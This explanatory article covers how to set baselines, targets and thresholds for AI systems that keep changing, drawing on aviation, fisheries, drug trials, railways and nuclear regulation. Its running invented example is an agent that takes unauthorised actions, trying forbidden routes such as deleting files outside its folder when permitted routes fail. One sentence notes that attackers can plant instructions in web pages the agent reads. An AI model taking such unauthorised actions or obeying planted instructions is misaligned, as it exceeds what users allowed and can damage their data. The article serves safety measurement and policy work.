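# Setting baselines, targets and thresholds for AI systems that keep changing

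## What are baselines, targets and thresholds, and what changes when a model does?

Baselines, targets and thresholds are reference values for interpreting a measurement. Suppose a test finds that an AI system misbehaves in 1.0% of its tasks. Whether that is good news depends on last year's rate (the baseline), the rate its developer hopes to reach next year (the target), and the rate at which somebody has to act (the threshold). Aviation and nuclear power have used such values for decades, mostly on equipment that stays the same for years. AI developers replace or update their systems every few months, and after each change somebody has to decide whether the old values still apply.

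A *system* includes the model, which is the trained program at its centre, the tools the model can use, the software and safeguards around it, and the setting in which people use it. In an invented example, a company sells an *agent*, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a user's computer. The company counts the tasks in which the agent does something nobody authorised, such as deleting files outside its own folder.

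The share of tasks with an unauthorised action is the *indicator*, a quantity that the company measures repeatedly to track safety or capability. Its value in January, 1.0%, is the *baseline* from which the company measures change. The *target* is the value the company wants to reach, which is 0.5% by December. A *threshold* is a value that requires a stated response when the indicator crosses it, and the company has two. The *alarm level* is 1.5%, at which the company opens an investigation. The *limit* is 2%, and the company must stop selling the agent if the indicator crosses it.

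Aviation uses nearly the same vocabulary. The *Safety Management Manual* (2018) of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, uses indicators, targets and "triggers" (called alarm levels here), and describes the baseline as "the datum point from which progress can be measured". ICAO also explains why an indicator should usually be a rate. If air traffic more than doubles between July and August, the rate of altitude violations falls even if controllers record three in July and six in August. Similarly, an AI agent's unauthorised actions may rise from 10 a month to 30 only because it has three times as many users.

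Targets and alarm levels are easy to confuse. If the example agent's June figure is 1.2%, the company is moving away from its target but doesn't have to investigate. At 1.6% it must investigate, though it may find nothing wrong. ICAO cautions that a triggered indicator is not necessarily a sign of failure.

### Two distinctions

A *fixed baseline* is tied to one date, system or state of the world and does not change. A *rolling baseline* moves forward with each new version or period. A company with a fixed baseline compares every later version of its agent with January's 1.0%. With a rolling baseline, it compares version 5 with version 4, whatever version 4 scored, so small drops in performance can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows.

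Thresholds also differ in how many systems they cover. A company or regulator derives a *system-specific threshold* from one system's properties and use, while a *common threshold* applies to all systems of a kind. Either can be based on either kind of baseline. In the table below, every rule sets the limit at twice the baseline. The average for all agents on the market in January is 1.2%.

| | System-specific threshold | Common threshold |
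|---|---|---|
| **Fixed baseline** | This agent stays under twice its own January rate: 2 × 1.0% = 2.0%, in every later year too | Every agent stays under twice the January average: 2 × 1.2% = 2.4% |
| **Rolling baseline** | This agent stays under twice the rate of its previous version: 2.6% if that version scored 1.3% | Every agent stays under twice the current average: 1.6% once the average has dropped to 0.8% |

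All four cells have real examples. In one ICAO example, an organisation has 100 runway excursions (aircraft leaving the runway) per million movements in 2018. It aims for 50 by 2022, with milestones of 78, 64 and 55 for the years between. The baseline is fixed, and the target and milestones built on it apply only to that organisation. ICAO also describes a rolling method for setting triggers, which adds one or two standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings scatter) to the indicator's average over the preceding period. The more the readings vary, the further the triggers are above the average. If the example agent's monthly readings averaged 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the triggers for the next period would be 1.2% and 1.4%.

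AI developers' own policies include common thresholds with a fixed baseline. OpenAI asks whether each model gives novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for novel weapons that depends on whether a team would "otherwise" need one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. To explain "otherwise", a footnote gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Each threshold is common only to one company's models.

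A proposal from November 30, 2026 would set a common threshold with a moving baseline, human ability. OpenAI called on leading developers to accept shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to RBC-Ukraine's news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The limits could rise as human abilities grow and as confidence in safety measures increases.

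Some thresholds need no baseline. The US Federal Aviation Administration's ceiling on catastrophic failures, for example, does not depend on how any earlier aircraft performed. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the ceiling as fewer than one failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

### Four ways to move the 1.0%

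A change in the model can move the indicator, but so can a change in the tools and safeguards around the model, in the test, or in the world where people use the system. With a little more detail about the invented agent, we can change these last three one at a time.

Suppose the company's test has 1,000 tasks. In 900 of them the permitted route works and the agent takes it. The other 100 are dead ends, where the permitted route fails but a forbidden one would work. The model tries the forbidden route in 20 of these. A filter that checks each action before it runs stops half of the attempts, so 10 succeed, which gives the 1.0% rate. Suppose also that the company counts unauthorised actions in live use, where the rate is also 1.0% because the mix of work happens to be the same.

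The company installs a new model that is more persistent and tries the forbidden route in 30 of the 100 dead ends. The filter still stops half of these attempts, but the indicator rises to 1.5% and sets off the alarm.

**The tools and safeguards** can change while the model stays the same. If engineers improve the filter so that it stops 15 of the 20 attempts, 5 get through and the company reaches its 0.5% target, though the model behaves no better than before. If they instead give the agent a new tool that the filter covers badly, and the filter stops only 4 of the 20, the rate is 1.6%. Campos and colleagues point out that changes like these can alter what a model is able to do without any further training, so they want developers to repeat evaluations at fixed intervals.

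**The test.** Evaluators decide that dead ends are the informative part of the test and raise their number from 100 to 200 in a new set of 1,000 tasks. The same model behind the same filter now makes 40 attempts, of which 20 succeed. The result is 2.0%, which puts the agent at its limit although its behaviour has not changed. A revised test therefore needs either a new baseline or a way to convert old results into new ones.

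**The world can change.** The test still reads 1.0%, because nobody has touched it. But customers have started giving the agent harder jobs, and 150 of every 1,000 live tasks are now dead ends. The model attempts the forbidden route in 30, the filter stops 15, and the live rate is 1.5%. Attackers could produce the same rise by planting instructions in web pages that the agent reads. A company that watches only its test would miss both changes. Campos and colleagues recommend tracking some indicators outside the company as well, such as growing criminal use of language models.

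A release often changes several of these at once, and the changes can cancel out. If the persistent model, with its 30 attempts, runs behind a filter that stops two thirds of them, 10 succeed. The indicator is 1.0%, as it was in January, although the model now tries forbidden routes 50% more often and depends more heavily on its filter. A company can separate the effects of the model, the safeguards and the test by rerunning the evaluation with one of them swapped at a time, provided that it has kept the old versions. It cannot isolate the effect of a change in users this way, because it cannot recreate last January's users.

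Measured rates also vary by chance. If the true rate is 1.0%, about one in twelve runs of a 1,000-task test will produce a rate of 1.5% or more, even when nothing has changed. With 10,000 tasks, that would almost never happen.

### How a frontier safety framework works

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier" models) set out their most important thresholds in a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy on how the company will test for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such policies. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use. Nine contain *capability thresholds*, which describe abilities that would create a severe risk without added protections, and eight give conditions for halting development.

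The mechanism is an if-then rule. The developer first works out how a model could contribute to a disaster, for instance by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It then describes the ability that would make this plausible, tests each new model for it, and commits in advance to safeguards that must be in place once a model has it. A capability threshold is therefore usually not a limit in the sense used above, because a model may cross it if protections are strengthened. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the first version of Anthropic's policy as a set of capability levels, required protections for each, and a commitment to pause if the protections were not ready in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to carrying out the industry recommendations on its own.

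OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". According to METR, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI announced its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, Astra, in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026. According to OpenAI, Astra could, given suitable tools and access, find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

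Developers can set thresholds on the computing power used in training, on estimated risk or on capability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the three. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since small models can turn out to be dangerous and large ones harmless. People care about risk itself, in deaths or dollars, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for frontier AI. Most developers have chosen capability as a compromise. The Forum concedes that capability thresholds can miss how people use a system after release, which is the fourth source of change in the example.

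Campos and colleagues propose linking capability to protection with paired indicators. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A *key control indicator* is a proxy for how well the protections work. For any tolerated level of risk, each value of the risk indicator implies a minimum value of the control indicator. In an example they label fictional, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

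For the invented agent, the risk indicator is the number of attempts per 1,000 tasks, and the control indicator is the share of attempts the filter stops. The 2% limit, or 20 successful actions per 1,000 tasks, stands in for the tolerated risk. If the agent makes *a* attempts per 1,000 tasks, the filter must stop at least 1 − 20/*a* of them. At January's 20 attempts, the company could do without the filter. At 40 attempts, the filter has to stop half of them, and at 100, when the model tries the forbidden route in every dead end, 80%. If the company cannot build a filter that good, Campos and colleagues would have it suspend development until it can. Tracking both indicators also reveals the case in which a worse model and a better filter cancelled out, leaving the rate of successful actions at 1.0%.

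Nobody has a formula this clean for real dangers, and Campos and colleagues admit that linking capability scores to quantities of risk remains difficult. Developers' frameworks in 2025 were even further from such a formula. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic and OpenAI had paired thresholds with safeguards but described both mostly in words. xAI required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, but it had not tied those limits to any particular safeguard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes another developer that scores risk out of 64 before and after its protections but sets no maximum score for the remaining risk.

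Law now requires some of this structure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, calls for measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A signatory whose models keep improving will therefore have to keep writing new thresholds.

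### How long a baseline lasts

Outsiders mostly learn about a model's evaluation results from its *system card*, the document in which the developer reports them. Each card describes one model at one moment, and newer models soon follow. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model clearly more capable than that one. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), it was publishing the report for Opus 4.6 by February 10, 2026. In the system cards for both models, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out a threshold for automating AI research was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. OpenAI made its announcement about Astra on September 1 and, according to its *Safety* news page, announced GPT-6 Cyber nine weeks later, on November 5. These announcements come from individual companies and don't measure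 how often the lead changes hands, but they suggest that a "latest model" baseline stays useful for only months.

The policies that contain the thresholds change at a similar pace. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some edits concerned governance or wording, but version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated AI research and version 3.3 revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August, after Astra had neared the Critical level.

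## How does a standard slip when each version is compared with the last?

The idea that a standard can slip without anybody deciding to lower it comes from fisheries science. In a 1995 paper, *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries*, the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes as normal the stocks it found at the start of its career and measures later losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk further, and the new scientists take the smaller stocks as normal. Each scientist may correctly judge the change within their own career, but earlier losses go uncounted, so managers who set recovery targets from experience aim too low.

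Most researchers test the idea by asking older and younger people about the same place. If baselines shift, the older group should remember a richer environment or report a steeper decline. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) covers 73 such studies from 30 countries, with 77 separate measures. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the measures and younger people in 9, while 13 showed no clear direction. Soga and Gaston leave out the 13 unclear measures and report 55 of 64, or 86%. Including them lowers the share to 71%. For the depletion of natural resources, mainly fish, the result is 22 of 23.

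This count ignores the size of each difference, which varies widely. In Alaska, the share of people who had noticed worse water quality and supply was over 70% lower among younger generations than older ones, while some other studies found almost no difference. Soga and Gaston also suspect that fisheries researchers did not always publish when they found no effect of age, and they could not measure how far older people misremember the past. None of the studies followed a population over time, so none directly observed a baseline falling.

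The evidence for shifting baseline syndrome is weaker among professionals, who set the thresholds for AI systems, than among the public. In *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021) asked 44 people who manage or monitor birds in England, some of them volunteers, about the current, maximum and target numbers of six species. Experience had no significant effect on the answers, and the differences were so small that they would hardly matter in practice even if a larger sample confirmed them. In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey, Massimino and colleagues (2020) did find the syndrome in the British public, using large online questionnaires on ten bird species. A plausible explanation for the difference is that people who monitor birds have written counts to consult.

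Written records don't stop a standard from slipping if the procedure for setting it leaves them out. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* gives the example of the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. In 2012 the British government's conservation advisers based its restoration objectives on the previous ten years of data, although historical records showed two centuries of loss. An AI company that compares each release only with the one before is using a similar procedure, with a baseline that goes back only one version.

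### Eight versions, each 10% worse

Suppose the company with the invented agent lets each new version take unauthorised actions up to 10% more often than its predecessor, perhaps because the new version is faster or cheaper. If every version uses the full allowance, the rate rises from January's 1.0% to 1.0% × 1.1ⁿ after *n* versions, which is 1.10% after one version, 1.46% after four and 2.14% after eight. All eight versions pass their check, but the eighth takes unauthorised actions more than twice as often as January's agent and exceeds the 2% limit.

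Testing may not reveal the slide while it is happening. If the company runs each version through 2,000 trials, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) for the difference between two measured rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ is

√[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/2,000 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/2,000 ].

For the first step, from 1.0% to 1.1%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.01 × 0.99/2,000 + 0.011 × 0.989/2,000) = 0.0032, or 0.32 percentage points. The real change is 0.10 points, about 0.3 standard errors. The company expects 20 failures from the old version and 22 from the new one, a difference it could not distinguish from chance.

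The company expects 20 failures from January's agent and 43 from the eighth version. Their failure rates differ by 1.14 points, or 2.9 times the standard error of 0.39 points. Analysts often consider a difference of about two standard errors too large to attribute to chance. By that rule, comparing the eighth version with January's agent would reveal the slide about five times in six, while comparing one version with the next would flag a difference about one time in twenty.

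A larger test is an expensive way out. To detect one 10% step four times in five, the company would need about 163,000 trials of each version. Comparing with January costs nothing extra if the old result is still valid, and the expected difference passes two standard errors at the sixth version. (A company that compares itself with competitors' latest models can slip in the same way, together with its competitors.)

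### Biocreep

The example is a worst case, since real versions sometimes improve. Drug regulators face a more realistic mixture of better and worse versions. Once a proven treatment exists for a serious disease, researchers usually cannot ethically give patients a placebo, so they test a new drug against the existing one. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that in a *non-inferiority trial* researchers try to show that any difference in effectiveness is small. A slightly weaker drug can be worth having if it is easier to take or has milder side effects. But the next drug may then be tested against this weaker one, and after several rounds an approved drug might work no better than a placebo. Medical statisticians call this *biocreep*.

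Suppose patients on placebo relapse at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the first drug, and each new drug must keep at least half of its predecessor's effect. Statisticians halve such ratios on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio could fall to 1.22 for the first successor, 1.11 for the second and 1.05 for the third, which is almost no effect. If every new drug must keep half of the *first* drug's effect, the minimum stays at 1.22.

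Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated how often such a chain goes wrong. Each chain had 11 trials. The first compared a drug with placebo, and the next ten each compared a new drug with the current standard under the half-effect rule. They varied the quality of the new drugs and the size of the trials, ran each setting 1,000 times, and counted a drug as ineffective if its true ratio was 1.10 or less.

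When each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial, ineffective drugs passed in at most 6.0% of chains of trials, and in under 1% for most settings. The risk rose when the old drugs lost some of their effect. In one set of simulations, the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs fell steadily from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last, and ineffective drugs passed in up to 16.3% of chains. The figure was 23% in one setting where the new drugs also tended to be slightly worse than the current standard.

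Larger trials gave little protection against this decline. With the drug quality that produced the 6.0%, raising the number of relapses or deaths per trial from 100 to 500 cut the rate to 1.0% when the drugs' effects were constant, but only from 16.3% to 10.2% when they declined. Researchers don't test the new drug against placebo. They add the old drug's historical advantage over placebo to the new trial's result, so if that advantage has shrunk, the sum is too high however many patients take part. Overestimating the first drug has a similar effect. In the setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined most closely, chains that later admitted an ineffective drug had usually begun this way, and the first ineffective drug typically appeared around the ninth trial.

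An AI company takes the same risk when it reuses an old version's stored score after its users or tasks have changed. It is also worse off than the simulated regulators in two ways. First, a new drug in the main simulations became the comparator only if its estimated effect was larger than the old one's, whereas a software company usually compares with the latest release, whether or not it is better. Second, a drug that must keep half of its predecessor's effect can lose less at each step, whereas the agent's allowed increase is 10% of its failure rate, so it grows as the rate does, from 0.10 points for the first new version to 0.19 for the eighth.

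The amount of biocreep also depends on what counts as a loss. *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) found that the risk could be high even when the old drug's effect stayed constant. The study counted a drug, such as a weaker antibiotic for pneumonia, as harmful if it fell too far below the best existing treatment, even if it still beat placebo. That standard suits the agent better, because a doubling of the agent's failure rate matters even if it is still much safer than an agent without a filter.

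There is little sign so far that biocreep has done harm in practice. FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010) reported that GAO auditors had found no evidence of it in US drug approvals. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) found that the new treatments in 63 registered trials were on average better than the old ones.

*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) used the margins and sizes of 174 real trials to estimate how likely an accepted treatment was to be worse than the old one. The median was 56%, assuming that 69% of the candidates were worse to begin with, which is hard to reconcile with the favourable average of 2011. If half were worse, the average across trials is 36%. Typical margins are still a weak filter, since under the more pessimistic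 assumption they reduce the share of worse treatments only from 69% to 52% on average.

Medical devices resemble AI models more than drugs do, because manufacturers release successive generations of the same product. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, warns of biocreep when manufacturers test coronary stents or heart valves only against the previous generation. Such trials often allowed relative margins above 1.5. If two successive generations each used the full margin of 1.5, the rate of bad outcomes would be multiplied by 2.25, a larger increase than across the agent's eight versions.

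### Keeping an older comparator

The remedies in medicine all reintroduce an older or stronger comparator. The 2015 simulation study recommends always testing against the best available treatment. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, proposes basing the margin at least partly on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* tests all the lengths of a treatment course in one trial, which avoids the slippage that can occur when a course is shortened step by step.

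Another remedy is to add a placebo group. *Through the looking glass* reports that the European Medicines Agency suggested doing this wherever possible, because if a trial can't show the difference between a good drug and a useless one, any new drug will look equivalent to the existing one. Anything that makes the two treatment groups more alike has the same effect. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if only 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a worse drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

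Giving patients a placebo is often unethical, but an AI company can run the equivalent of a placebo group in a closed test environment. It can give the same tasks to January's agent, the previous version, the new version, and the new version with its filter switched off, which serves as the placebo. If the new version scores as well without the filter as with it, either the filter does nothing or the test is too easy to show its effect. A tie between the old and new versions is then poor evidence that nothing has slipped.

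### A rule without a margin

European railways have a stricter rule, at least on paper. GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, requires a new system to be globally at least as good as the existing one. "Globally" means that one part may become riskier if another part makes up for it, but total risk must not increase. Under the European Union's common safety method of 2009, as described in Global Railway Review, a country has to apply codes of practice for a significant change or compare the new system with an equivalent reference system under GAMAB. If neither is possible, it has to estimate the risk explicitly. In a flowchart by Castellani (2017), from a training course on the method, the first step is to decide whether the change is significant. If it isn't, the operator only has to justify and document that decision. A series of small changes could therefore go through without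 the comparison unless somebody adds them up.

With perfect measurement, GAMAB would stop the agent's slide at the first step, because 1.1% is worse than 1.0%. But the company tests each version with 2,000 trials, so it has to decide how to handle chance variation in the results. There are three obvious ways to apply the rule.

It can compare the raw scores. A new version that is exactly as good as the old one then fails about half the time.

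The company can choose to reject a new version only if its score is worse than the old one's by more than two standard errors. Equally good versions then nearly always pass, but a version with 34 failures also passes when the old one had 20. A version with a true failure rate of 1.5% would pass about seven times in ten. The rule allows no margin in principle, but in practice the test allows one several times larger than the 10% that the company allowed explicitly.

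It can also require the new version to score better than the last by two standard errors. This keeps out worse versions, but also almost all equally good ones. To pass four times in five, a new version would need a true rate of about 0.3%.

More trials reduce the problem slowly. With 200,000 trials per version, the hidden margin in the second method shrinks to about 6%, which is still enough for the standard to slip over many releases. The margin applies only once if the company compares every version with the original agent, but it applies again at every release if each accepted version becomes the next reference system. An operator that replaces a signalling system every few decades can tolerate this repetition more easily than a company that ships several models a year.

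### When the fixed baseline misleads

A company that compares each new version only with January's agent makes the opposite error. Suppose several good releases bring the failure rate down from 1.0% to 0.3%, and then a bad one raises it to 0.8%. The agent now fails more than twice as often as last month, but compared with January it still shows a 20% improvement. Comparing it with the previous version shows a rise of 2.1 standard errors.

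A fixed baseline can also lose its relevance. If January's agent could only sort files and today's agent makes purchases, the old 1.0% describes a different job. Conservationists face a similar problem. Soga and Gaston note that some ecosystems have changed too much to be restored. The historical state still shows how much people have lost, but it cannot serve as the target. A comparator can also be unhelpful because it is very good. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) points out that when the existing treatment is highly effective, a new one may fail the usual criteria and still benefit public health.

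Finally, the company may have withdrawn the old model and be unable to run it again. January's stored score is still usable if the test and setup have not changed at all. If they have changed at every release, the company has to chain its comparisons, testing January's agent against version 1 on one test, version 1 against version 2 on the next, and so on. Each link adds chance error. With 2,000 fresh trials of both versions at every link, the total rise over eight versions has a standard error of about 1.09 points, so the rise of 1.14 points is only about one standard error, compared with 2.9 standard errors in the direct comparison. A company that wants a fixed baseline therefore has to keep the old model, its tools and its filter in working order.

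Each baseline misses something the other catches, so it makes sense to keep both. The table shows the expected change, measured in standard errors, for three histories of the agent with 2,000 trials per version. Positive numbers mean the agent got worse.

| History of the agent | Against the previous version | Against January (1.0%) | Against the best version so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow slide from 1.0% to 2.14% over eight versions | +0.4 | +2.9 | +2.9 |
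| Sudden relapse from 0.3% to 0.8% | +2.1 | −0.7 | +2.1 |
| Slow slide from 0.3% to 0.78% over ten versions | +0.3 | −0.7 | +2.1 |

A slow decline that follows a period of improvement doesn't show up against either January's baseline or the rolling one. To detect it, the company has to raise the fixed baseline when a version is clearly better and never lower it, as the medical advice to use the best available treatment implies.

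Choosing the baseline by best score creates another problem, because the best score is partly luck. If nine versions all had a true rate of 1.0%, the lowest of their nine scores would be about 0.7% on average, so a tenth version with the same true rate would look worse. Before adopting the best-scoring version as its baseline, the company should test it again and use only the second result. It should also keep January's figure, because only a fixed baseline shows the total change since the start.

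## Should limits be set for each system or be the same for all?

The invented agent has a limit of 2% because its company set the limit at twice the January rate. If the agent had started at 3%, the same rule would have allowed it 6%. A regulator could instead hold every agent on the market to 2%, but then a tool that tidies photo folders would face the same limit as one that moves money between bank accounts. Neither rule looks right as it stands. The US nuclear regulator had a similar problem with its reactors, and settled on calculating risk separately for each plant and applying the same limit to all of them.

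### Why the same score can mean different risks

A rate of 1.0% means 10,000 unauthorised actions a year if customers give the agent 1 million tasks, and 1 million if they give it 100 million. The damage from each action depends on what the agent can access and whether a person checks its work before anything irreversible happens.

Access matters at least as much. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add to the world's yearly losses from cybercrime. The estimate is $135.8 billion if anyone can download the model, $67.9 billion if anyone can use it through a public interface, $39.3 billion if that interface has filters, and $0.32 billion if only vetted customers have access. The model and its test scores are the same in all four cases. The multipliers for each type of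 access are the researchers' own guesses (they simply set free download at twice public access), so the figures only illustrate the effect of access.

The quality of the test also affects what a score means. An agent that completes 300 test tasks without a failure could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30,000 tasks without a failure, that upper limit drops to about 0.01%. In tests of dangerous abilities, the result also depends on how much effort the evaluators make. Anterola and colleagues cite an evaluation of simulated network attacks in which models did up to 59% better when evaluators let them use 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) instead of 10 million. A developer that stops at 10 million tokens will therefore make its model look safer than a longer test would. Performance had not levelled off even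 at 100 million tokens.

### Why developers shouldn't each choose their own

These are all reasons to set limits to suit each system. But in practice the developer sets them, because it knows the system best, and it benefits from lenient limits.

Two releases in April 2026 show how limits can differ between companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as "High" for cybersecurity under its own framework and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks that would have required a response. An earlier version had put off defining one, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues argue that such differences put pressure on the stricter company to loosen its rules. One comparison of two releases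 can't show that a company has done so, though the incentive is clear.

Outsiders also need a common measure to check developers' results. OpenAI used its own internal setup to run GPT-5.5 on part of CyberGym, a test of exploiting real software flaws, and reported a score of 81.8%. The best public result on the full test was about 20%. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from the model, the choice of tasks or the setup.

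Developers can agree on the wording of a limit and still apply it differently. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the policies of six member companies and finds nearly the same biological threshold in all of them, based on whether a model gives people with little training significant help towards a weapon. Each policy uses some version of the word "significant", but none sets an amount. The Forum acknowledges that this leaves developers to use their own judgement and makes comparison harder.

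Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to AI developers deciding how much risk is tolerable. They point out that safety-critical and defence systems already have to meet established risk thresholds, and argue that an AI model used in such a system should meet them too. The limit would then be the same for all technologies doing the same job, rather than for all AI systems. This works best where the job already has a limit, but a general-purpose assistant does thousands of jobs, and most of them have no limit.

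In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose that regulators decide how much risk is acceptable and companies work out which capabilities and safeguards keep their own systems within that limit. Regulators then wouldn't have to prescribe safety measures that may be out of date a year later, and a company that finds a cheaper way to reduce risk could use it.

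### A harm budget

A simple formula shows how a common limit on harm can produce a different limit for each system. Suppose a regulator allows each system 10 harmful events a year. The model sometimes attempts a harmful action, and the safeguards miss a known share of the attempts. The permitted rate of attempts per task is then

permitted rate = budget / (tasks per year × share missed by safeguards).

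| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1 million | 100 million | 1,000 |
| Share of attempts missed | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Permitted rate of attempts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Attempts per year at that rate | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful events per year | 10 | 10 | 10 |

System B has safeguards ten times as good as System A's but does a hundred times as much work, so its model's permitted rate is a tenth of System A's. The limit also gets stricter as a system does more tasks. If System A goes from one million to five million tasks a year with no other change, its permitted rate drops to 1 in 50,000, and a model that complied in January may exceed the limit by summer.

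System C is plainly a bad model, since it attempts something harmful in one of every ten tasks, yet it stays within the budget because hardly anyone uses it. A company could exploit this weakness by splitting one large product into fifty small ones, each with its own budget of 10. Harm also adds up across systems. If 30 systems each use up a budget of 10, the public suffers 300 harmful events. A workable rule would need to cap the rate of harmful attempts however little a system is used, and set a budget for the company or the whole market as well as for each system.

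The formula assumes that every missed attempt causes one harmful event, that all events are equally bad, and that the model behaves in use as it did in the test. It also assumes that the safeguards miss the same share of attempts for every model, although a more capable model may choose actions that a filter can't recognise.

The method fails first for **rare catastrophes**. A regulator would not accept 10 of them a year, but suppose it accepts one every thousand years, which is a budget of 0.001 a year. System B's permitted rate is then one in a billion tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, the company would have to run about three billion test tasks without a failure, compared with 300,000 for the ordinary budget. No company can run a realistic test of that size, so developers have to check whether the model is able to cause the catastrophe at all.

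**Failures can also happen in clusters.** An average of ten events a year could mean roughly ten every year, or a 1% chance each year that somebody publishes a trick that defeats the safeguards and 1,000 events follow before the company fixes the problem. The formula gives the same result for both. Correlation can also distort the estimate of how well the safeguards work. Suppose System B has two filters, each of which misses 10% of attempts. If their misses are independent, 1% of attempts get past both. If both miss the same attempts, 10% get through, and the system causes 100 harmful events a year.

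**The share missed** is usually the least certain input. If testers make 100 attempts and System B's safeguards miss one, the estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. At the permitted rate, the true number of harmful events could be from less than one to 54 a year. If the safeguards miss none of the 100, the formula divides by zero and sets no limit. A cautious regulator would use the upper end of the plausible range, which is about 3% after 100 attempts with no misses. System B's permitted rate would then be 1 in 300,000 until the company had tested more.

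### How the US nuclear regulator did it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades reactors' results on performance indicators by colour. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), a green result needs no extra oversight, a white result may lead to extra oversight, a yellow result requires the regulator to take specific action, and a red result means an unacceptable loss of safety margin. Even a red result leaves some margin before the public is at undue risk.

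One of the original indicators measured the share of time a safety system was out of service. In 2000 the upper end of the green band for emergency power was 2.5% at every plant. But a plant with several other ways to cool its core loses little when a generator is being repaired, while a plant with a different design may depend heavily on that generator. NRC's *Mitigating System Performance Index (MSPI)*, a training module, lists the use of one threshold regardless of risk as one of the old indicator's faults. The indicator also used short spells out of service as a stand-in for unreliability, and could count one failure in a support system several times.

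In April 2006 the NRC and the industry replaced this indicator with the Mitigating System Performance Index, after a pilot at 20 plants. For each monitored system, such as emergency power or high-pressure injection of cooling water, the calculation has two parts:

index = sum of [importance × (time out of service − baseline)] + sum of [importance × (failure probability − baseline)].

The baselines are industry figures, but the importance of the equipment comes from the plant's own risk model. Importance is how much the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core would rise if the equipment went from certainly working to certainly not working. The index is therefore roughly the extra yearly chance of core damage from the plant performing worse than the baseline. The limits on the index are the same for every plant: one in a million for white, one in 100,000 for yellow and one in 10,000 for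 red.

In an invented example, two plants each have a backup pump that is out of service 2% of the time, against a baseline of 1%. At the first plant, the pump has an importance of 0.00002, so the extra risk is 0.01 × 0.00002, or 2 in 10 million, and the result is green. The second plant has fewer alternatives to the pump, so its importance is 0.0005. The extra risk there is 5 in a million, and the result is white. The old rule would have given both plants the same colour.

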